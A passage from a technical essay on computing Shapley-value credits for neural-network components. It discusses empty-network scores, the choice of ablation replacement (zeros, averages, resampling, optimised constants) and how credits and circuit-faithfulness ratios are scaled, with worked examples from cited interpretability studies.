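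Adamczewski, Li and van Gool (2024), in *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, come close to the same mistake in their explanation, though not in their numbers. Their example is a three-neuron layer in a network that gets 90% right when intact and 10% with the layer removed. They calculate credits of 25, 25 and 30.3, which sum to 80 apart from rounding, and they correctly give the total as v(N) − v(∅). But when they describe how a coalition forms, they equate the first neuron's gain with the score of the network that has only this neuron, without subtracting the 10. Code based on that description would give each neuron 3.3 points too much.

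### What a credit of 80 points means in Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag gave their Space Invaders network 12 input neurons, which received a compressed version of the last two frames, and six output neurons, one for each action. Evolution added one more neuron, and 51 connections remained after pruning. They lesioned a connection by stopping it from passing on signals, and a neuron by doing this to all its connections. They tested about 70,000 different combinations of lesions and scored each lesioned network by its average over 16 games.

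They calculate the figure of 23% for a credit of 80 by taking the empty network's score as zero. The text of their article does not give that score, but as an illustration, the score from random play or from either of their two control networks can be used in its place. The intact network scores 337.

| Zero point | Its score | Total to share | Share for a credit of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of actions | 148 | 189 | 42% |
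| Evolved network with noise as input | 175 | 162 | 49% |
| Evolved network with shuffled weights | 129 | 208 | 38% |

None of these players is the fully lesioned network. A network without connections gets no input from the screen, so its six outputs stay constant and it presumably repeats one action for the whole game. If that action is "no action", the player never fires and scores nothing, and 23% is about right. If the action includes firing, the player will hit some aliens by accident.

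The noise-fed network is a better clue to the missing score than the other two controls. It is the evolved network with different input, and input makes no difference once all the connections are gone, so its fully lesioned score is the missing score. This is also the "blinded" network, in which no connection had a considerable credit. If its credits sum to about zero, the empty score is close to its intact score of 175 points, and a credit of 80 is about half the total.

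Even if each of the 51 credits looks negligible, their sum can be large. If they averaged about 3.4 points, they would sum to 175, and the empty score would be zero. Adding up the credits would show what the empty score is, for either the noise-fed network or the normal one, and Fakhar and Hilgetag published the data needed to do this. The sum can also be checked, because removing all 19 neurons leaves the same empty network as removing all 51 connections. The neurons' credits and the connections' credits should therefore have the same sum, apart from sampling error.

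The paper's main findings are about which neurons and connections rank highest, so they don't depend on the choice of zero point, which changes only the percentages.

The 1/n rule holds only approximately when credits are estimated from sampled orders. With 1,000 random orders, each of the 51 connections comes first in about 20, typically give or take four. An error of 100 points in the empty score would therefore shift most connections' credits by between 1.5 and 2.5 points, instead of shifting them all by about 2, and connections with nearly equal credits could swap ranks.

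### The networks that are almost empty

The empty coalition has a weight of only 1/n, but its neighbours are a larger problem. Every random order passes through each coalition size once, so Shapley's rule gives all sizes from 0 to n − 1 the same weight. In a network of 1,000 components, the coalitions with fewer than 100 components make up a tenth of every credit, and those with fewer than 500 make up half. (Other credit rules weight the sizes differently, and with them the empty score.)

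The more components a network can lose before it fails, the less of that weight falls on broken networks. Ghorbani and Zou removed filters in random order, 100 times, from two image networks. Inception-v3, which recognises objects in photographs, has 17,216 filters, and its performance collapsed after it lost about 10% of them. SqueezeNet, which they trained to tell men's faces from women's, has 2,976 filters and collapsed after losing about 20%. For Inception-v3, roughly nine tenths of the weight in each filter's credit therefore falls on networks that no longer work.

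If adding a filter to a broken network changes nothing, the coalitions in which the network is broken contribute only zeros, which shrink every credit in the same proportion and don't change the ranking. Ghorbani and Zou use this to save time. For each random order, they remove filters from the intact network, stop when accuracy falls below a threshold, and count all the remaining gains as zero. This makes the calculation about ten times faster. Zhang and colleagues, in their study of language-model layers, instead left heavily ablated models out of the average. For a network like Inception-v3, this would make the credits about ten times larger.

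Stopping early also changes the total, because the gains along each order sum to the intact accuracy minus the accuracy at the point where the order stopped. SqueezeNet gets 98% of faces right, and Ghorbani and Zou stopped its orders at 60%. If accuracy is just below 60% at that point, the credits sum to a little over 38 points instead of the 98 required by their stated axiom.

Sixty per cent is also about what this network can score without using the image. The test faces are 60% one sex and 40% the other, so a broken network that always gives the same answer scores 60% or 40%. Ghorbani and Zou's plots show accuracy dropping sharply from 60% to 40%. In a full Shapley calculation, a filter that switches a broken network from the rarer answer to the more common one would earn 20 points for that order of adding filters.

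Such accidents could outweigh real contributions. Broken versions of SqueezeNet carry about four fifths of the weight, so a filter that made this switch in one broken coalition out of a hundred would receive 0.8 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.16 points. That is about twelve times the average filter's share of the 38 useful points, which is 0.013, and the filter would not have helped the network to recognise anyone. Stopping at 60% prevents this, which is a better reason for doing it than speed.

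Held and Yang stopped removing attention heads in each order once fewer than half remained, saying they wanted credits to reflect what a head does when most of the model is present. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) adopts the same limit. Held and Yang subtract the empty model's accuracy, which satisfies the textbook definition but doesn't affect the result, because these estimates never reach the empty model. The credits divide what the model gains in going from half its heads to all of them.

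Saving computation can instead give nearly empty layers more weight. Adamczewski and colleagues shorten the calculation by considering only coalitions that lack a few neurons, and note that they may also include coalitions that have only a few. Both groups are small enough to evaluate quickly. For example, a layer of 64 neurons has 64 coalitions that lack one neuron and 64 that contain just one. If both groups get equal weight, half of each neuron's credit comes from layers that are almost empty.

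*Compositional RL* defends the full average. It defines a model's strength in a team as its Shapley value, which measures the model's expected usefulness over every coalition it might end up in. That makes sense when the players are whole language models, since someone might well use a team of one or two. But a filter in Inception-v3 would be in a network of 100 filters only if an experimenter removed the other 17,116 to calculate its credit.

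## Choosing what stands in for a removed component

When an experimenter removes a neuron, the next layer still needs an input in its place. The value the experimenter supplies is called the reference state. Changing it can change the score of every coalition except the intact network, where nothing is replaced, so it can also change which components get the most credit. An error in the score of the fully ablated network alone doesn't change the ranking, because it shifts every credit by the same amount.

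### Two neurons, two rankings

In a toy network, the output is the sum of two neurons' activations, a₁ + a₂. On one input, a₁ = 4 and a₂ = 1, so the output is 5, which matches the target. The score is minus the absolute error, so the intact network scores 0, the maximum. Over a dataset, neuron 1's activation averages 4 and neuron 2's averages 0. To remove a neuron, we can replace its activation with zero (zero ablation) or with its dataset average (mean ablation).

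| Intact neurons | Output with zeros | Score | Output with averages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −5 | 4 | −1 |
| 1 | 4 | −1 | 4 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −4 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

If we replace removed neurons with zeros, neuron 1 adds 4 points and neuron 2 adds 1, in either order. Their credits are 4 and 1, which total 5. If we use averages instead, neuron 1 adds nothing in either order, which makes it a null component, and neuron 2 still adds 1. The credits are then 0 and 1, which total 1.

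Each pair of credits sums to its own v(N) − v(∅), so the efficiency axiom doesn't determine which pair to use. Neuron 1 supplies a constant 4 that the output needs and that is the same for every input. Only zero ablation gives the neuron credit for that constant. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies attention heads that emerge while language models are learning to reason, describes the difference in the same way. A head's output is its average over a reference dataset plus a deviation that depends on the input. Replacing the output with zeros removes both parts, while replacing it with the average removes only the deviation.

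One reason to distrust zero ablation is that its credits can depend on where a network adds a constant. If we subtract 4 from neuron 1's activation and add a fixed 4 to the output, the network still gives the same output for every input. But zero ablation now gives neuron 1 no credit, while mean ablation gives credits of 0 and 1 for both versions. *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) adopts an axiom against this kind of dependence for methods that credit the pixels of an image. Under this axiom, credits should stay the same if a network takes its input in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. The reference value is converted along with the input, so 0 °C becomes 32 °F. Using zero in both versions would compare the input with two different temperatures.

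Zero is a less arbitrary replacement for some components. A dead brain cell sends no signals, and many artificial neurons output exactly zero when they are off.

### How to compute each replacement

Zero ablation needs no preparation. The experimenter runs the network on an input, replaces the removed component's output with zeros, and runs the later layers as usual.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output on every input with the component's average output over a reference dataset, measured in the intact network. Ghorbani and Zou removed filters this way in *Neuron Shapley*, as Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*.

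Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another, randomly chosen input, rather than with an average. Because the result depends on which input is drawn, a coalition's score is an average over many draws. A common variant, counterfactual or interchange ablation, uses a matched input, such as the same sentence with different names.

Optimised ablation searches for the constant that least harms the model's performance when it replaces a component. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour, starts from the component's average on the task. It then adjusts that constant by gradient descent, in batches of 20 examples, to lower the model's loss with the constant in place. It checks the loss on separate examples every 50 steps, and stops after 1,000 steps, or sooner if 150 steps bring no improvement.

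To see how the methods differ over a dataset, suppose the toy network receives three inputs. Neuron 1 is always 4, and neuron 2 takes the values 1, 3 and −4. The targets are 5, 7 and 0, so the intact network is always right. The neurons' averages are still 4 and 0, but the constants that minimise the average absolute error are their medians, 4 and 1.

| Replacement | Empty score | Credit of neuron 1 | Credit of neuron 2 | Total |
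|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | −4 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 4 |
| Averages | −2.67 | 0 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Values from a random input | −3.11 | 0 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| Optimised constants | −2.33 | 0 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

The optimised constants give the smallest total. Li and Janson prove that this always holds when an experimenter replaces a single component's output with a value that doesn't depend on the input. Such a value is either a constant or a random draw from several constants, and the average loss over random draws can't be lower than the loss with the best constant.

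Optimised ablation is hard to combine with Shapley values, however. The best constant for one component depends on which others are missing, so an exact calculation would need a new search for every coalition, or about a million searches for 20 components. Li and Janson face the same problem when searching for small sub-networks, and it makes two standard search methods unusable with optimised ablation. *MIB* fits one constant for each component separately and reuses it. This takes far less computation, but a network filled with separately fitted constants is not necessarily the best network that ignores its input.

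### What the empty network becomes

Each replacement leads to a different fully ablated network, and so to a different meaning for the total.

| Replacement | What the empty network computes | What the total measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Whatever the remaining weights and biases produce | The gain over a network without the components |
| Averages | The same answer for every input, from a typical internal state | The gain from responding to the particular input |
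| Values from a random input | Its answer to some other input | The gain from reading the right input instead of a random one |
| Values from a matched input | Its answer to the matched input | The gain from the details in which the two inputs differ |
| Optimised constants | The best answer that ignores the input | The gain from seeing the input at all |

The descriptions assume that everything in the network passes through the components. In a transformer, the current token's embedding still reaches the output unless the experimenter replaces that too. For the two kinds of borrowed values, the descriptions also assume that all the values come from the same donor. If each component has its own donor, the empty network combines values from different inputs.

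The choice of replacement matters for the digit classifier whose credits for recognising 3s summed to −5. The sum was negative because the network always answered 3 with all its hidden neurons at zero. Mean ablation and optimised constants don't solve the problem, because the output layer still receives the same numbers for every picture and names the same digit each time, though perhaps not a 3. If the hidden neurons instead take their values from one random picture, the fully ablated network names the digit in that picture, which is a 3 about one time in ten. Its accuracy on every digit is then about 10%, so the credits for each digit sum to about 85.

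If the experimenter always borrows replacement values from a picture of a different digit, the empty network is almost always wrong. Its score is close to zero, so the credits for each digit sum to nearly the intact accuracy of 95, the total in the textbook axiom. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports a similar difference in tests of language models. Its accuracy measure had a floor of about 0.5 under zero ablation and 0 with values from contrasting inputs, so it had to correct the scores before comparing them. Some researchers define their scale using the empty network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, uses a fully mean-ablated model.

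### How much the choice changes results

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2-small, using sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to supply the recipient's name. They ablated each attention head and feed-forward block in turn and measured how far the model's predictions moved from those of the intact model. For the median component, the optimised constant moved the predictions 11% as far as zeros did, 18% as far as resampling did and 33% as far as averages did.

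Li and Janson explain the gap by separating two kinds of harm. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which can make the later layers treat the input as a different one or put them in a state that never arose in training. None of the four replacements carries any information about the current input, so all four delete the same information. Li and Janson therefore attribute all the damage beyond the optimised minimum to spoofing.

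That conclusion depends on what counts as a contribution. In the toy network, replacing neuron 1 with zero does 4 points of damage and replacing it with the optimised constant does none, so all 4 points would count as spoofing. But deleting neuron 1 from the network still does 4 points of damage.

The choice of replacement also changed how components ranked. Li and Janson compared the other methods with counterfactual ablation, because it changes only the names in a sentence and so disturbs the model less. The rank correlation with it was 0.59 for zeros, 0.83 for both averages and resampling, and 0.91 for optimised constants. Counterfactual ablation is itself one of the disputed methods, so these figures show only how closely the others agree with it, and zero ablation agrees much less than the others.

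Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, used the same sentences to retest a circuit, a small set of components that supposedly does the task. Earlier researchers had identified the circuit and found that it recovered 87% of the intact model's preference for the right name when they replaced everything else with averages. Miller and colleagues made small changes to this test, and some versions gave scores above 100% or below zero. Resampling gave lower scores than averages, although the difference was statistically significant only when they replaced whole components, not individual connections. With averages, the score also rose steadily with the number of sentences averaged.

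To find out what caused such differences, they turned to a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so that its correct circuit was known. At each position in a string, the program outputs the fraction of characters so far that are an x. One connection carries only each character's position in the string. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy from another string, so resampling the connection never changes the output. Replacing it with zeros destroys the information, and the network fails. An earlier study had tested three automatic circuit finders, all based on resampling, against the connections the network needs under zero ablation, and all three made mistakes. The three finders made no mistakes when judged against the connections it needs under resampling.

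A component can be null under one reference state and essential under another, so the experimenter's choice of replacement helps determine which components are guaranteed zero credit.

The choice of replacement matters most when few components are intact. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with GPT-2-small's architecture, found a small circuit for each of a set of predictions, and tested each circuit in two ways, with three replacements for the removed components.

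| Test | Zeros | Averages | Values from another input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the circuit: predictions that change | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Replace everything else: predictions that survive | 33% | 5% | 3% |

Replacing the circuit gives nearly the same result under all three methods, but when only the circuit is kept, it looks much better under zero ablation than under the other two. Oskin found that most of what a model's components contribute at a given position works against the token the model predicts. Zero ablation removes this opposition along with everything else outside the circuit, so the correct token can score higher than it does in the intact model.

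*Circuit Condensation* (2026) gives a similar warning about circuits found using replacement values from altered prompts. In a code-completion test, two of these circuits scored 0.00 when averages replaced everything outside them, while a third scored 0.92. The paper suggests that sensitivity to the choice of replacement grows with the share of the model's connections cut. This matters for Shapley values because coalitions with fewer than half of the components intact carry about half the weight in every credit.

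When researchers remove only a few components, different replacements often give similar results. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, replacing the five selected attention heads with averages lowered performance by 36% on school-level maths problems and 55% on plain arithmetic. Replacing them with zeros lowered it by 41% and 60%. The differences between the two methods are well within the variation between samples of questions. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) zeroed circuits in five language models on six tasks, then repeated the experiments with averages and reached the same conclusions. *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked 24 groups of components in GPT-2-small by their role in recalling facts. The feed-forward block of the first layer came first whether components were replaced with zeros, averages or swapped values, and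 only the size of the effects depended on the method.

So the most important components tend to rank high whatever replaces them, while the middle of the ranking depends more on the replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested the replacements on a harder target, backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. It measured how well a ranking separates backup heads from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with resampling, 0.70 with random noise of matching size and 0.75 with averages. The paper's own ranking, which accounts for joint ablations, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four. Shapley values also draw on joint ablations, so they may share some of this stability. None of these experiments computed Shapley values, so we don't yet know how much a ranking by Shapley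 credit would change with the replacement.

Even a single replacement method disturbs some components more than others. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats each ablation as a dose whose size depends on how far the replacement lies from the component's normal output on that prompt. Replacing an output with zero therefore gives a different dose than replacing it with an average, and both doses vary from prompt to prompt. A component may look important because the replacement happened to lie far from its usual output. Testing several doses instead of running a single ablation would reveal this.

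### Contrasts instead of neutral references

Methods that credit a model's inputs faced the same problem earlier. A loan model can't run without a value for the applicant's income, so these methods also need a stand-in. Many researchers looked for a neutral one, such as a black image. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that it's better to choose the stand-in according to the comparison that the explanation should make.

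The choice of stand-in values can greatly change the credits. Suppose a system recommends applicants to a removals company, and outputs 1 only for men who lift well. Half of the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. Consider the credits for a man who lifts well. If the stand-in values for sex and lifting are drawn evenly from all possible combinations, each feature gets a credit of 0.375. If they are drawn from the actual applicants, being a man gets 0.05 and lifting gets 0.45. The system treats the two features in the same way, but nine in ten applicants are men, so being a man hardly sets this applicant apart.

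The total also changes, from 0.75 to 0.5. For a single reference r, the credits for an input x sum to f(x) − f(r), where f is the model's output. Merrick and Taly prove from additivity that credits relative to a group of references are the average of the credits relative to each member. The same holds for components, since resampling a network's activations amounts to playing one game per donor and averaging the results.

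An average can also hide what happens in the separate games. One of their models predicted 210 bike rentals for a particular hour. The hour of the day got an average credit of only 3 rentals, yet it had the largest effect of any feature in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. Some reference hours were busier and others quieter, so the positive and negative credits mostly cancelled. With components, resampling lets you detect this cancellation by looking at the spread over donors, whereas mean ablation gives only one number per coalition.

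An example from a real loan model shows why it helps to choose the comparison group deliberately. The model gave one high-income applicant a default risk of 0.28, high enough for rejection. Merrick and Taly explained this score first relative to all applicants, whose average risk was 0.14, and then relative to accepted applicants only, whose average risk was 0.05.

| Feature | Credit relative to all applicants | Credit relative to accepted applicants |
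|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Ratio of debt to income | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Three features that looked irrelevant in fact counted against the applicant. Someone who wants to know why the bank said no needs the second comparison. Similarly, an experimenter who wants to know which heads help a model choose the right name should take replacement activations from a sentence that differs only in the names.

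### Familiar states and real absence

One argument for replacing a component with values close to its normal activations is that they give more trustworthy credits. A network learns to handle the internal states that real inputs produce, and training does not prepare it for others. If replacing a component with zeros produces an unfamiliar state, the network's score falls for reasons that have little to do with that component. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that replacing activations introduces interaction effects that grow with the distance between the original and the replacement.

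But an average of familiar states may not be familiar itself, just as the average of many photographs is a grey blur unlike any of them. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) measured how far several common interventions move a network's internal states from their natural range, and found that even a shift along a single average direction took them outside it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) lists similar objections to averages, including that they remove variation the model may depend on. It uses them anyway because a stricter test based on resampling was much harder to pass, and it treats the loss of accuracy as tolerable.

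Each resampled value is one the network produces on a real input, but combining values from different inputs can create a state that no real input produces. If all the removed components take their values from the same donor input, the intact and fully ablated networks are both in states that real inputs produce, while every partly ablated network mixes two inputs. The fully ablated network, which is troublesome under zero ablation, is then less of a concern than the partly ablated ones, whose scores are doubtful.

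An experimenter could pick donors that match the components still intact. For input features, this means drawing the missing values only from cases that share the known ones. Merrick and Taly show that this method can give credit to a feature the model never uses. Suppose the removals company hires every man, whether or not he can lift. All the good lifters among its applicants are men, so when we know only that an applicant lifts well, the matching cases are all men and the expected output rises to 1. Sex and lifting then get 0.05 each, although the model ignores lifting, because the known lifting ability determined the value filled in for sex. Every input in the calculation is realistic, but the credits reflect the applicant data as well as the model.

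The opposite objection is that averages and borrowed values remove only what varies between inputs and keep whatever the inputs share, as Miller and colleagues stress. In the test with two people's names, the next word should always be a name. An average over such sentences therefore still gives the later layers this information, and the components that normally work it out get no credit. Miller and colleagues suggest using zeros to include that step in the analysis and averages to take it for granted. Averaging over ordinary text instead of test sentences would also remove this information, but it would move the network further from the task.

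Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, look for a reference state that truly represents absence. Any score can be split into simple games, one for each group of inputs. They argue that a stand-in that removes an input should switch off every game involving that input and create no new ones, so the right reference values should give the simplest breakdown.

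Their worked example is a function of two inputs,

f = w (x − 2)(y − 3),

evaluated at x = 3 and y = 4, where f = w. The natural reference values are x = 2 and y = 3, because either one makes f zero. With these, the score is a single game that pays w when both inputs are present, and each input gets w/2. With x = 1 and y = 1 as references instead, f is 2w when both inputs are masked, −2w with only x present and −w with only y present. One game has become four, worth 2w, −4w, −3w and 6w, and the credits are −w for x and 0 for y. They sum to w − 2w = −w, exactly as the efficiency axiom requires. A bad reference therefore leaves no trace in the sum, and the only warning sign here is the complicated breakdown.

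Applying the idea to real image classifiers gives evidence against the usual stand-ins. Ren and colleagues measured the strength of the effects that a replacement left behind or created, so lower is better.

| Images | Zeros | Averages | Blurring | Values that match the visible pixels | Learned values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.17 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Small colour photographs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

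Zeros were worst for the digits and averages were worst for the photographs, so neither is a safe default. The learned values did best, as expected, since they were chosen to simplify the breakdown. This doesn't establish that they stand for absence, because a network's true reasoning may be complicated. Still, someone crediting a small number of components could use the same test, computing the breakdown under several reference states to see which produces the fewest sizeable games.

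The best replacement often depends on what the credits are for. Someone who plans to delete components to make a network smaller should use whatever will fill the gap afterwards, which is usually zeros. If the average can easily be added to the next layer's bias, the average is the better choice. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zeros for a similar reason, because it studies what happens when a group of heads is turned off completely. It treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads, and makes no claim about how they work. Someone who wants to know how a network tells one input from another has more reason to use values from a contrasting input, and should describe the contrast along with the credits. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often leave the replacement value and the reference distribution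 implicit. Unless both are stated, a reader can't tell whether a component with zero credit is idle or does the same useful thing for every input.

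## Choosing the total and the scale for the credits

The choice of what replaces a removed component determines what the credits must add up to, which is the intact score minus the empty score. An experimenter can still change the units of the credits, or change the game so that the credits add up to a different total. Dividing every credit by the same positive number changes only their units, but changing the total can alter which components get the most credit.

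### Points, percentages and logarithms

The three-component classifier scores 94 when intact and 10 with all three components ablated. Its credits can be expressed in points or as percentages of either of two amounts.

| Scale | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points of accuracy | 43 | 28 | 13 | 84 |
| Share of the intact score, 94 | 45.7% | 29.8% | 13.8% | 89.4% |
| Share of the intact minus the empty score, 84 | 51.2% | 33.3% | 15.5% | 100% |

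Shares of the intact score leave 10.6% unassigned, which is the part the classifier gets by guessing. Anyone using this scale should therefore list the empty score as a separate entry. Shares of the difference between the intact and empty scores don't show how much of the score comes from guessing, or whether the components added 84 points or 2.

Some researchers divide the credits by their own sum so that they add up to one. For correctly calculated Shapley values, this gives the shares in the last row again. But any set of numbers with a positive sum can be normalised this way. The classifier's leave-one-out credits of 84, 54 and 24 become 52%, 33% and 15%, although they add up to almost twice what the components contribute together. The credits of 46.3, 31.3 and 16.3, which result from wrongly setting only the empty score to zero, become 49%, 33% and 17%. An experimenter can catch such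 mistakes by comparing the sum of the original credits with v(N) − v(∅), but readers who see only normalised credits can't.

*Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?* suggests taking the logarithm of the score when the components' effects multiply instead of adding up. The classifier's credits then become 1.30, 0.61 and 0.33, which sum to ln(94/10), or 2.24. These credits mean that A multiplies the accuracy by 3.7, B by 1.8 and C by 1.4, for a combined factor of 9.4. A's share of the total rises from 51% to 58%. In other systems the ranking could change too, because a logarithm gives more weight to gains that start from a low score. The method fails if the empty score is zero, since zero has no logarithm.

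### Credits that sum to one in yeast and worms

Kaufman and colleagues defined the empty score as zero and normalised their credits to sum to one. Their results suggest that this did little harm for the yeast. Besides computing Shapley values, they wrote the predicted survival of each mutant as a sum of terms, one for each set of genes that must all be intact. After they dropped the terms that were statistically insignificant or small, six remained.

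| Genes that must all be intact | Share of normal survival |
|---|---|
| *RAD18* and *REV3* | 0.26 |
| *RAD18* and *RAD24* | 0.17 |
| *RAD18* and *ELG1* | 0.12 |
| *RAD18*, *REV3* and *RAD24* | 0.20 |
| *RAD18*, *REV3* and *ELG1* | 0.15 |
| *RAD18*, *RAD24* and *ELG1* | 0.10 |

The method also allows a constant term for the empty score, which is the survival of yeast that lacks all five genes. No constant term remained in the simplified version, so the empty score was negligible or indistinguishable from zero. The six weights add up to 1.00, the survival of normal yeast. Splitting each weight equally among its genes gives *RAD18* 0.43, *REV3* 0.25, *RAD24* 0.18 and *ELG1* 0.14, which sum to one without normalisation. The fifth gene, *CTF18*, gets no credit in the simplified version but 4% in the full one. The statistical model that predicted survival for the missing mutants explained about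 80% of the variance in held-out experiments, so the second decimals mean little.

For the worms, the score has a natural zero, because the experimenters subtracted arrivals at a control spot from arrivals at the attractant. A worm that wanders at random should reach both spots about equally often and score about zero, and a worm that stays put also scores zero. A negative score means the worm avoids the chemical. Accuracy has no such zero, because a classifier that has learned nothing still gets some answers right.

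Even on a scale with a natural zero, the empty score may not be zero. The worms' eight untested pairs of sensory neurons might still lead them to the attractant. A positive empty score would then measure the attraction that the other neurons provide. Experimenters who use a different kind of score can often build in a similar control, for example by subtracting how often a model answers correctly without seeing the question.

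Normalising made it possible to compare how credit is spread among neurons for each attractant. The neuron pair ASE had the largest credit for all four attractants, and the credits for serotonin were spread more evenly than those for chlorine, cAMP and biotin. The normalised credits can't show whether worms are drawn more strongly to one attractant than to another, because each attractant's credits sum to one.

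### When percentages mislead

One of the worm's neuron pairs, ASH, has a negative credit, so Kaufman and colleagues conclude that worms would on average find the attractant better without it. The negative credit also means that the normalised credits of the other seven pairs must add up to more than one. If ASH had a credit of −0.2, the others would add up to 1.2, and a pair with 0.6 would have 60% of the total but only half of the positive credit.

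The distortion grows as the total approaches zero, and a negative total reverses every sign. In the digit classifier that always answers 3 when its neurons are silent, the neurons' credits for recognising 3s summed to −5. Dividing by that sum turns a credit of 10 into −200% and a credit of −15 into 300%, so ranking neurons by these percentages would put the most harmful one first.

A score can also have a small total because it combines two large effects that nearly cancel. Ghorbani and Zou looked for the filters that make the image network Inception-v3 easy to fool. An attacker altered each picture slightly so that the network would give it a randomly chosen wrong label. The score was the attacker's success rate minus the network's accuracy on unaltered pictures. The intact network scores about 100 − 74 = 26 points. With no working filters, both rates would be close to zero, so the total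 is also about 26. When Ghorbani and Zou removed the 16 filters with the highest credits, the success rate dropped to 0.1% and the accuracy to 67%. The score fell by about 93 points, more than three times the total, so credits expressed as percentages of the total would make little sense. By additivity, an experimenter can calculate credits for the two rates separately, and each set has a large total with a clear meaning.

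When a total is small or negative, points are the safest choice. Dividing each credit by the sum of the absolute values also keeps the signs and limits every share to between −100% and 100%, but these shares no longer measure how much of the performance a component accounts for.

### The total as a yardstick for circuits

Researchers who look for circuits use the same total in another way. To judge a circuit C, they ablate every component outside it and calculate

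f(C) = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(M) − m(∅) ),

where m(C) is the circuit's score, m(M) is the full model's and m(∅) is the fully ablated model's. The score is usually a logit difference, which measures how much more strongly the model favours the right answer than a particular wrong one. (Logits are the numbers that softmax turns into probabilities.) The denominator is the total in the efficiency axiom. A circuit gets 0 if it does no better than the fully ablated model and 1 if it matches the full model.

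This ratio can differ greatly from the sum of the components' credits, as the classifier shows.

| Circuit | Ratio f | Sum of its components' shares |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 71% | 85% |
| A and C | 36% | 67% |
| B and C | 0% | 49% |

B and C together receive almost half of the credit but have no effect without A. The ratio describes a single coalition, while each credit is an average over many coalitions.

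Some circuit studies leave the fully ablated model out of their measure. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) divides the performance gap between the model and the circuit by the model's performance, then subtracts the result from one. With accuracy as the score, this measure would give the circuit of B and C 11% for guessing.

The ratio can exceed 1 if the components outside the circuit lower the logit difference, so that ablating them raises it. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studies sentences whose opening words suggest a wrong reading. The circuits it found in a Pythia model scored 0.20 for one type of sentence and 3.48 for another. The paper describes the second circuit's logit difference as over 300% higher than the full model's. But the ratio compares gains over the fully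 ablated model, so a score of 3.48 means that the circuit's gain is 248% larger. How the two logit differences compare depends on m(∅).

The benchmark *MIB* builds its two main measures from this ratio. Each method for finding circuits has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards. One measure, CPR, is the average of f over all sizes, and higher is better. The other, CMD, is the average distance between f and 1, so 0 is best. On sentences where the model has to name the recipient of a gift, a gradient-based method reached a CPR of 3.20 and a nearly perfect CMD of 0.04 in the language model Gemma-2 2B.

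The two results are consistent because *MIB* selects different connections for each measure. For CPR it selects those with the most positive estimated effects, which leaves out connections that hurt the model's performance, while for CMD it selects those with the strongest effects in either direction. The first circuit is suited to improving performance and the second to explaining what the model does. A CPR of 3.20 is therefore no evidence that the circuit explains the model well.

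*MIB*'s baseline of randomly chosen circuits probably recovers almost none of the performance, even though it got a CPR of 0.25 to 0.32. The benchmark tests no size between half of the connections and all of them, and its CPR calculation joins those two points with a straight line. If f is 0 at one half and 1 for the full model, the area under that line is exactly 0.25.

The midpoint of the scale also needs careful interpretation. In its arithmetic task, *MIB* takes the replacement values from a different sum, so the fully ablated model answers that other sum and m(∅) is negative. If the model favours the right answer equally strongly for both sums, m(∅) equals −m(M), and a circuit with no preference between the two answers scores 0.5.

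*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) uses both measures to compare eight methods submitted by three teams. A combination of four existing methods reached a CPR of 2.43 on the gift sentences in GPT-2, and many other CPRs were also above 1.

Scores with different ranges are hard to average across tasks, so *MIB*'s leaderboard first passes every result through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A CPR of 1 becomes 0.73, and a CPR of 3.20 becomes 0.96. This stops one task from dominating the average, but a given difference between the resulting scores no longer corresponds to a fixed share of any model's performance.

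### Dividing by almost nothing

The ratio becomes unstable if the full model scores about the same as the fully ablated one. This rarely happens when scores are averaged over a well-chosen task, but it easily happens on single prompts. Suppose the full model beats the ablated one by 4 on one prompt and by 0.01 on another, and a circuit beats the ablated model by 3 and 1 on the same prompts. The circuit's ratios are 0.75 and 100, which average about 50. If we average the differences before dividing, the ratio is 4/4.01, or about 1.

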